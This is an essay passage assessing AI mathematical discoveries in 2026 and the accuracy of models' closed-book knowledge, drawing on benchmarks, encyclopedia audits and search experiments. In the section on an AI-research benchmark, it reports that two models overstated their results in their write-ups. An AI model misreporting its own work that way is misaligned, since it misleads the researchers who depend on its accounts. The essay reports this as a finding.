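AI companies announce successes and seldom say how often they failed. A database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 showed success rates of one to two per cent, with most of the successes on easier problems. Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

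Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a fairer test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish in a leading journal. Each model then worked alone:

1. It received the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
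2. It had a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet connection and no human help.
3. It could spend up to $300 and 72 hours trying to prove or disprove the conjecture.
4. A separate program checked that any proof was valid and was for exactly the same statement.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

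Astra's score looks little better than the results of two earlier sweeps by Google DeepMind:

| Attempt | Tried | Newly settled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

But the problems had become much harder. DeepMind took any problems that people had listed as open or translated into formal logic, and its nine results in May included variants and parts of problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, those nine results clearly resolved only four Erdős problems. Specialists cared about all of Astra's problems.

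With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts cost over $220,000. It completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none. But OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose writers already know the answers. A near-perfect score on a hard exam therefore doesn't mean that a model can solve every open problem it is given.

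### Two of Astra's solutions

One of the extra three was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is only 7. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of n numbers with this property, and conjectured that it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. Its cheaper successful attempt took 27 hours and cost $405, too much to count towards the benchmark score.

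Problem 548, from 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called *edges*, between some of them. A *tree* is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points. This is easy to see for k = 3, since with more than n/2 edges, two must share a point, but nobody had proved it for every k.

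Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Suppose the graph has m edges.

1. Put its points in any order, and mark a later point that has an edge to the first. There are 2m choices of an edge and the end that comes first, n − 1 positions for the other end and (n − 2)! orders for the rest. That makes 2m(n − 1)! possibilities.
2. Now choose a tree with k points. An argument that builds up from smaller trees shows that the same number is at most C + (k − 2)n!. Here C counts the possibilities in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of the tree that starts from the first point.
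3. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, C is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

So a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". The difficult part is choosing what to count and making the second step work, but every specialist in the subject already had the tools.

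The proof of Problem 548 is useful evidence about the role of broad knowledge, because people who knew everything it uses had decades to find the argument and didn't. The unit-distance counterexample depended on knowing two distant subjects, so a model's wide knowledge plausibly helped there.

### The results of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. This conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before, and the new proof settles it in every dimension. OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean the day after the models found it.

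The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is only 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. In Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge says the written version is more than 250,000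 pages long.

Williams quotes Tao's remark from March that mathematicians value this problem because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof may contain either or both, but it is so long and unpolished that nobody can yet identify its main new ideas.

Alpöge also did a good deal of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows what a leading mathematician and a model can do together, but their contributions are hard to separate.

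Three days later, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for *minimum spanning trees*. The problem is to connect all the points of a network, such as towns to be linked by cable, at the lowest total cost. For decades, researchers had looked for a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

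Strong evidence against the library view would be a checkable result that specialists had failed to get and whose main idea came from neither the literature nor the person writing the prompts. The Riemann proof meets the first condition but doesn't clearly meet the second. The spanning-tree algorithm is stronger evidence, because its human authors say the main ideas weren't theirs. Problem 548 may be the best case, though it is much less famous. Astra's one success in three attempts came outside the benchmark's fixed protocol, but a program checked the proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom mention no human help with the argument. In his summary, Bloom doesn't trace the main idea to earlier work, although specialists may still find a closely related one.

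### A training method that two models missed

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

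These models have read an enormous amount about machine learning, so missing background knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The difficulty of checking experimental results probably matters more. A proof checker gives a definite answer, while a training experiment is slow and expensive, and a small improvement may be due to chance.

Two newer models already had knowledge of the human method from their training. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that a researcher needs more than a large store of knowledge.

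GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Bloom's problems, so its poor result here doesn't show that models that do well in mathematics are bad at other research. A more informative test would give the strongest mathematical models a new training method that isn't in their training text.

### Breadth, practice, repetition and checking

Models already had most of their breadth when Patel asked his question in 2023, and the proofs came more than two years later. In between, developers trained models on problems with checkable answers and let them work for hours instead of answering at once. Models also made large gains on the ARC puzzles once they began to write out long reasoning. This is good evidence that breadth alone wasn't enough, but newer models also tend to know more, and the companies publish too little for anyone to tell how much each change contributed.

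Adamczewski and Bloom mention a more direct test of whether looking things up helps. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures about number sequences, Adamczewski found that giving models a similar collection of mathematics papers made no difference to their accuracy. The parameters may already have contained what the models needed from those papers, or the conjectures may have been hard for reasons that reading couldn't fix.

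Repeated attempts help if somebody can recognise a success. A model with a one per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. If it writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can pick out the valid one. Without a checker, a mathematician might have to read 100 manuscripts, each presented as a correct proof. When mathematicians invited AI solutions to ten unpublished problems in February 2026, one of the organisers complained that a model will produce a "solution" about 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right.

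A person can do the checking on a smaller scale. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a 1983 problem about a method for finding a function's lowest point. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him proofs that failed, but they often contained useful steps before the mistake, which he saved and fed back to it. After about 12 hours over three days he had proved a simplified version, and he proved the full result a few days later.

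In these cases, models produced possible connections, and a checker threw out the bad ones. Gwern had included a critic in the daydreaming loop for the same reason. But the successes don't support Gwern's suggestion that fixed parameters might be enough to explain the lack of discoveries. The models behind the Erdős proofs needed a good problem, enough time and, in most cases, a reliable way to reject mistakes, but they didn't need to learn permanently from each attempt or think in the background.

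Patel's medical example is harder for the same reason. A model might propose a thousand treatments by connecting papers as Swanson did, but no computer could check them overnight. Swanson waited about two years for a trial of his proposal, and it included only 32 people.

### Whether the library view can absorb this

Farrell and colleagues expected models to help find patterns that no individual could see, so they could accept the unit-distance result as an unnoticed connection in the existing literature, of the kind Swanson had shown to exist. The result may even help answer Shalizi's open question of whether cultural traditions can achieve things that individual minds cannot.

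Swanson, however, chose the library's papers, read them and proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease himself. Nobody did the equivalent work when Astra tackled problem 548. Bloom supplied the question, and Astra found the argument using techniques from its training text.

Ordinary libraries lacked capability because people had to do the thinking. The system can do original work, so comparing it to a library no longer supports the precedent argument, though "library" may still be a fair description of where its techniques come from.

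The library view is better supported when it comes to choosing questions. People posed all the famous problems above. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. In May 2026 François Charton, who builds AI systems for mathematics, still thought that creating whole new theories was "completely out of reach". Results since then have mainly answered existing questions, so they don't settle whether he was right.

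A case from 2025 falls somewhere in between. Five mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson, were studying the ways to reorder a set of items, such as a pack of cards. With a colleague at Google DeepMind, they looked for complicated structures among these orderings using AlphaEvolve, which has a language model write computer programs and keeps improving the best ones. When the number of items was a power of two, its program shrank from about 50 lines to about five. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve for hypercubes, which are cubes in many dimensions, but when the mathematicians studied the short program, they discovered that it was producing enormous ones. Williamson said the structure had been there for 50 years "in front of our nose".

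## How accurate and complete a model's knowledge is beside an encyclopedia or web search

The precedent argument is based on the assumption that language models have superhuman breadth. But only correct information counts as breadth, and a model writes fluently about a subject whether or not its parameters contain anything reliable on it. Ordinary exams are a poor check on breadth because the questions examiners think of are mostly about well-documented subjects.

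### A million articles without looking anything up

LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that models write closed-book, avoids this problem by letting the model choose its own subjects. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, describe how it grows from a single article:

1. The model writes about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who ran military research in the Second World War, and marks links to other subjects as Wikipedia does.
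2. The system drops links to generic subjects such as "engineer" and merges different names for the same thing, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany".
3. The model writes an article on each remaining subject, and the links in those articles supply the next round.

GPT-5-mini wrote just over a million articles. A DeepSeek model and Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote about 120,000 each, and shorter runs on topics such as ancient Babylon brought the total to roughly 1.3 million.

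Checking all of this would have cost too much, so Saeed and Razniewski audited 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten single facts from each article. A program then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's content couldn't influence the results. It searched Wikipedia and, separately, 133 reputable websites. GPT-4.1-nano marked a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicted it, and as unresolved if the evidence didn't mention the matter. A human annotator checked a sample of its Wikipedia verdicts and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

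A random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's subjects came out like this:

| Subjects | Supported | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 that Wikipedia covers | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 that only other sites cover | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| 122 with no usable evidence | – | – | – |

Leading models score above 90 per cent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, so 68.4 per cent looks low. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the difference to gaps in the evidence, which certainly explain some of it. Their companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics. Wikipedia confirmed four of the article's ten claims and contradicted none, and other websites confirmed five of the remaining six.

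But invented details would also be counted as unresolved, because nobody publishes corrections of claims that nobody has made before. The 1.2 per cent is therefore a minimum, and the true share of false claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers could be as high as about 32 per cent. The companion paper warns that growing an encyclopedia this way can produce imaginary subjects, so some of the 122 subjects without evidence may not exist.

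Even so, GPT-5-mini holds far more knowledge than any person. At ten claims per article, the rates in the table imply that a checker could confirm between five and six million of the model's claims. English Wikipedia, with seven million articles, is much bigger, but it had no article on 43 per cent of the sampled subjects. Where the other websites had usable evidence, that evidence supported most of the claims.

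### Three models, three encyclopedias

The share of supported claims fell as the articles moved away from Bush. It was 94 per cent for subjects one link away and 56 per cent for those six links away, although refuted claims never exceeded 2 per cent. The other models followed a similar pattern. These are the shares of supported claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers:

| Model | Subjects all three models wrote about | Subjects from the model's own list |
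|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 64.5% |

When the evidence could settle a claim at all, each model was right at least 94 per cent of the time.

The three models started from the same article, yet only 20,417 subjects appear in all three encyclopedias. That is 7.3 per cent of all the subjects any of them covered, or about 17 per cent of each model's own list. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models' knowledge differs, and they cite earlier research in which changing the starting subject affected the results no more than repeating the run did. Their conclusion goes a little too far, because the low overlap mainly shows that models link subjects differently. Each list stopped at about 120,000 subjects, and a model that hadn't reached a subject by then might still have written a good article about it.

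### Two hundred answers and twenty web pages

A source can cover a subject and still repeat the same few facts about it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured how many different claims models make. They tested 27 models, the newest being GPT-5, on 155 topics that included people and events from 12 countries. They sent each model 200 requests per topic, based on real users' requests for writing help. They then used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into 69.5 million claims, and a program to group the claims that implied each other.

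Grouping statements by similar wording can fail to separate a claim from its negation. On a common measure of similarity, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" scores 0.94 out of 1 against the same sentence with "not" added.

Wright and colleagues then used a formula that ecologists apply to the variety of species in a sample:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of the four makes up 97 per cent of its claims and the others 1 per cent each, its diversity is about 1.2.

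Wright and colleagues compared the models with the first 20 Google results for each topic. The models scored about 1,055 on average when working closed-book. Putting passages from those web pages in the context added about 739. The pages themselves scored about 1,311 more than the closed-book models, though the margin of error is nearly as large as that difference. But the method is unfair to the web, and more pages would have widened the gap. They estimate that 20 pages capture less than a fifth of what the web has on a topic, while 200 answers capture between 20 and 80 per cent of what a model would write.

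Nearly all the models fell below the web pages, probably for two reasons. Twenty pages usually have twenty writers with different interests, while a model's answers all come from the same parameters. Wright and colleagues also limited the models at each step to the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, which excluded the rarest continuations. A model may therefore contain much more knowledge than its answers show.

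Small models scored about 239 points higher on diversity than medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 228 points lower. Larger models store more facts, so these scores probably don't measure how much a model knows. They don't depend on whether claims are true, and a small model that gives a different wrong date every time gets credit for each one. The scores are better evidence of what users will come across than of what the parameters contain. Newer models in most families were more diverse than their predecessors, with sharp rises for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3.

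Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained the most from retrieval, and gains were larger where the search results were themselves more varied. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States. They also compared the closed-book claims with Wikipedia in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five of eight countries. They did not match the local-language articles better for any country, so a model can cover a country and still omit much of what its own people have written about it.

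### Right, wrong and declined

GPT-5-mini is a small model, and larger ones should know more. The testing company Artificial Analysis compares them on AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 closed-book questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

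Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, which also include those it declined or got partly right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If R is the percentage of all questions it got right and W the percentage it got wrong, then R − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − R), so it got about 59 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong.

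The same arithmetic works for the 2025 models in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers on the current leaderboard, and Carbon has the highest net score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored barely above zero. The table probably understates progress, because the 2026 models took a version of the test without the questions that had become too easy.

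Fable is the better choice for someone who wants as many answers as possible, but Carbon is better for someone who can't check them. Leaving partly right answers aside, Carbon was right about 93 per cent of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76 per cent. A low hallucination rate means little by itself, though, because a model that never answered would score zero. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

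### Why rare facts go first

Suppose a person's birth year could be any of 100 years. Storing the year lowers a model's prediction penalty by about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) each time the year appears in the training text. That adds up to about 66,000 bits for a president's birth year that appears 10,000 times, but only about 13 for a village mayor's that appears twice. Both years take up about the same space in the parameters, so when space is short, training reduces the average penalty much more by keeping the president's. Training also makes only two small adjustments to the parameters for the mayor's year, and later text can easily undo them.

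Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies fit this, since models stored half as much per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. LLMpedia is weaker evidence because claims about subjects far from Bush were harder to confirm but were not refuted more often.

A catalogue that has no entry for a mayor returns nothing. A language model can't do that, because its probabilities for the next token have to add up to 1. After "The mayor was born in", most of the probability goes to plausible years, and the model writes one of them. If ten years are equally likely, it will be wrong nine times out of ten, and the sentence will read like one it would write about the president. To avoid this, the model would have to give more probability to an answer like "I don't know". Web pages seldom contain that answer, because a writer who doesn't know the mayor's birth year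 usually leaves it out.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but their scoring has to reward declining. A test that counts only right answers favours guessing over declining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Under Artificial Analysis's net score, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the score only when p is above one half. The model then needs a good estimate of p to decide whether to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered most of the SimpleQA questions wrongly and almost never declined, so it evidently had no useful estimate or didn't use it.

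Longer reasoning helps a lot with puzzles and mathematics, but it can make a model's factual writing less accurate. In a trial on 500 articles, Saeed and Razniewski let GPT-5-mini reason more before writing, and the share of refuted claims rose from 4.5 to 8.2 per cent. They think the model added more speculative detail. Having it first write a fact sheet with a confidence figure for each entry reduced the share to 3.6 per cent.

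### Sources, corrections and dates

For more than four months in 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Wikipedia's rule that claims need a source didn't prevent this. But the page's edit history showed when the false claim was added and from which internet address, and when an editor removed it, the page was corrected for every reader.

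A claim in a model's parameters comes with no record of its source. Each LLMpedia article has a panel showing which earlier article led the model to the subject, but not where the facts in the article came from. A checker may well find a source afterwards, but it might not be where the model got the claim. Researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an answer, as Ruis and colleagues did, but this requires access to the training text and a great deal of computing.

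Correcting a model's parameters is also less reliable than correcting a page. A developer can train the model on the right answer, but the reversal curse suggests that a model trained on "A is B" may still give the old answer when asked about B. A user can put the right information in the context, but that helps only in that conversation. Without search, a model's information also stays as old as its training text until the developer trains it again.

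Databases and encyclopedias that people maintain also go out of date. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* that two widely used databases of political leaders have not been updated for a decade or more, because updating such a database can take thousands of hours. An encyclopedia's advantage here depends on whether people still edit it.

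Readers of an encyclopedia also share one text, which they can argue about. Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write about Dutch colonization in South-East Asia from different political standpoints. Per thousand words, the left-leaning versions used 5.6 more words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" than the conservative ones, while accuracy hardly changed. Two users could each get an accurate article with a different slant, and neither would see the other's version and object to it.

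### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known encyclopedia written by a language model. xAI hasn't published how it produces the articles. An earlier comparison by Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, which Saeed and Razniewski cite, found the articles' wording quite close to Wikipedia's, but that doesn't show the articles are accurate.

Saeed and Razniewski tested accuracy on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers. They had GPT-5-mini write its own closed-book articles on the same subjects and took up to ten claims from each article on both sides:

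| | GPT-5-mini, closed-book | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Supported by other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by other websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Saeed and Razniewski were comparing Grokipedia with their own system, so this isn't an independent audit. Article length also matters, because a longer article has room for more obscure details, which a checker is less likely to find elsewhere. If the sampled claims are typical and both sets of articles make the same number of claims per word, a Grokipedia article contains more than three times as many supported claims as GPT-5-mini's, and about eight times as many refuted ones. Which encyclopedia is better depends on how much a reader minds the errors. The test suggests that staying close to Wikipedia's wording doesn't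 guarantee accuracy.

### Letting the model search

A model that searches can attach a source to each claim and find what has changed since its training. Zhu and colleagues tested how well this works for politicians' careers, which researchers usually compile by hand. One such database needed more than 30 research assistants.

They measured *precision*, the share of a system's claims that are right, and *recall*, the share of the known facts that it finds. If an official held 20 posts and a system lists 16, of which 12 are real, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. The *F1 score* combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which here is about 67 per cent.

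Zhu and colleagues first tested reading alone, giving models the same online encyclopedia pages on 197 Chinese officials that trained assistants had used. The leading models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants had. People easily miss posts in a long page, and this has little to do with how much they know.

Next, a model searched the web for information on 398 politicians from the United States and other wealthy democracies. It repeated a cycle of searching, reading and updating a report, typically 15 to 25 times per person, and could use what it found to choose its next search. For example, once it learned that the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim had run the UN's environment programme, it could search for later positions that his name alone might not have turned up. It linked every claim in its report to an archived source.

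Having the model find and read scattered documents raised recall by 31.4 points and lowered precision by 5.2, compared with extracting the same kinds of facts from Wikipedia pages. With Wikipedia and similar sites blocked, recall was still 24.3 points higher. Recall is overstated for every system, because Zhu and colleagues built the list of true facts by pooling what the systems had found and keeping what the sources confirmed, so a post that every system missed wasn't counted. Wikipedia's editors also leave out minor posts on purpose. But the model still condensed the documents into a fuller record than Wikipedia's volunteers had, and libraries have always left that work to people.

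The last experiment tested whether the condensing was necessary, since some models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. Zhu and colleagues kept the retrieved documents the same and changed only how much of them the extracting model received. The results are in percentage points relative to using the Wikipedia page:

| What the model received | Typical length | Recall | Precision | F1 |
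|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the documents, whole | 300,000 tokens | +8.8 | −2.8 | +4.5 |
| Selected passages | 30,000 tokens | +17.2 | −0.9 | +10.4 |

The model did better with a tenth of the text than with the full version. Recall fell as the input got longer, and in several comparisons it also fell as the share of text in other languages rose. The full version contained every fact in the short one, so the model must have missed many facts that were in its input.
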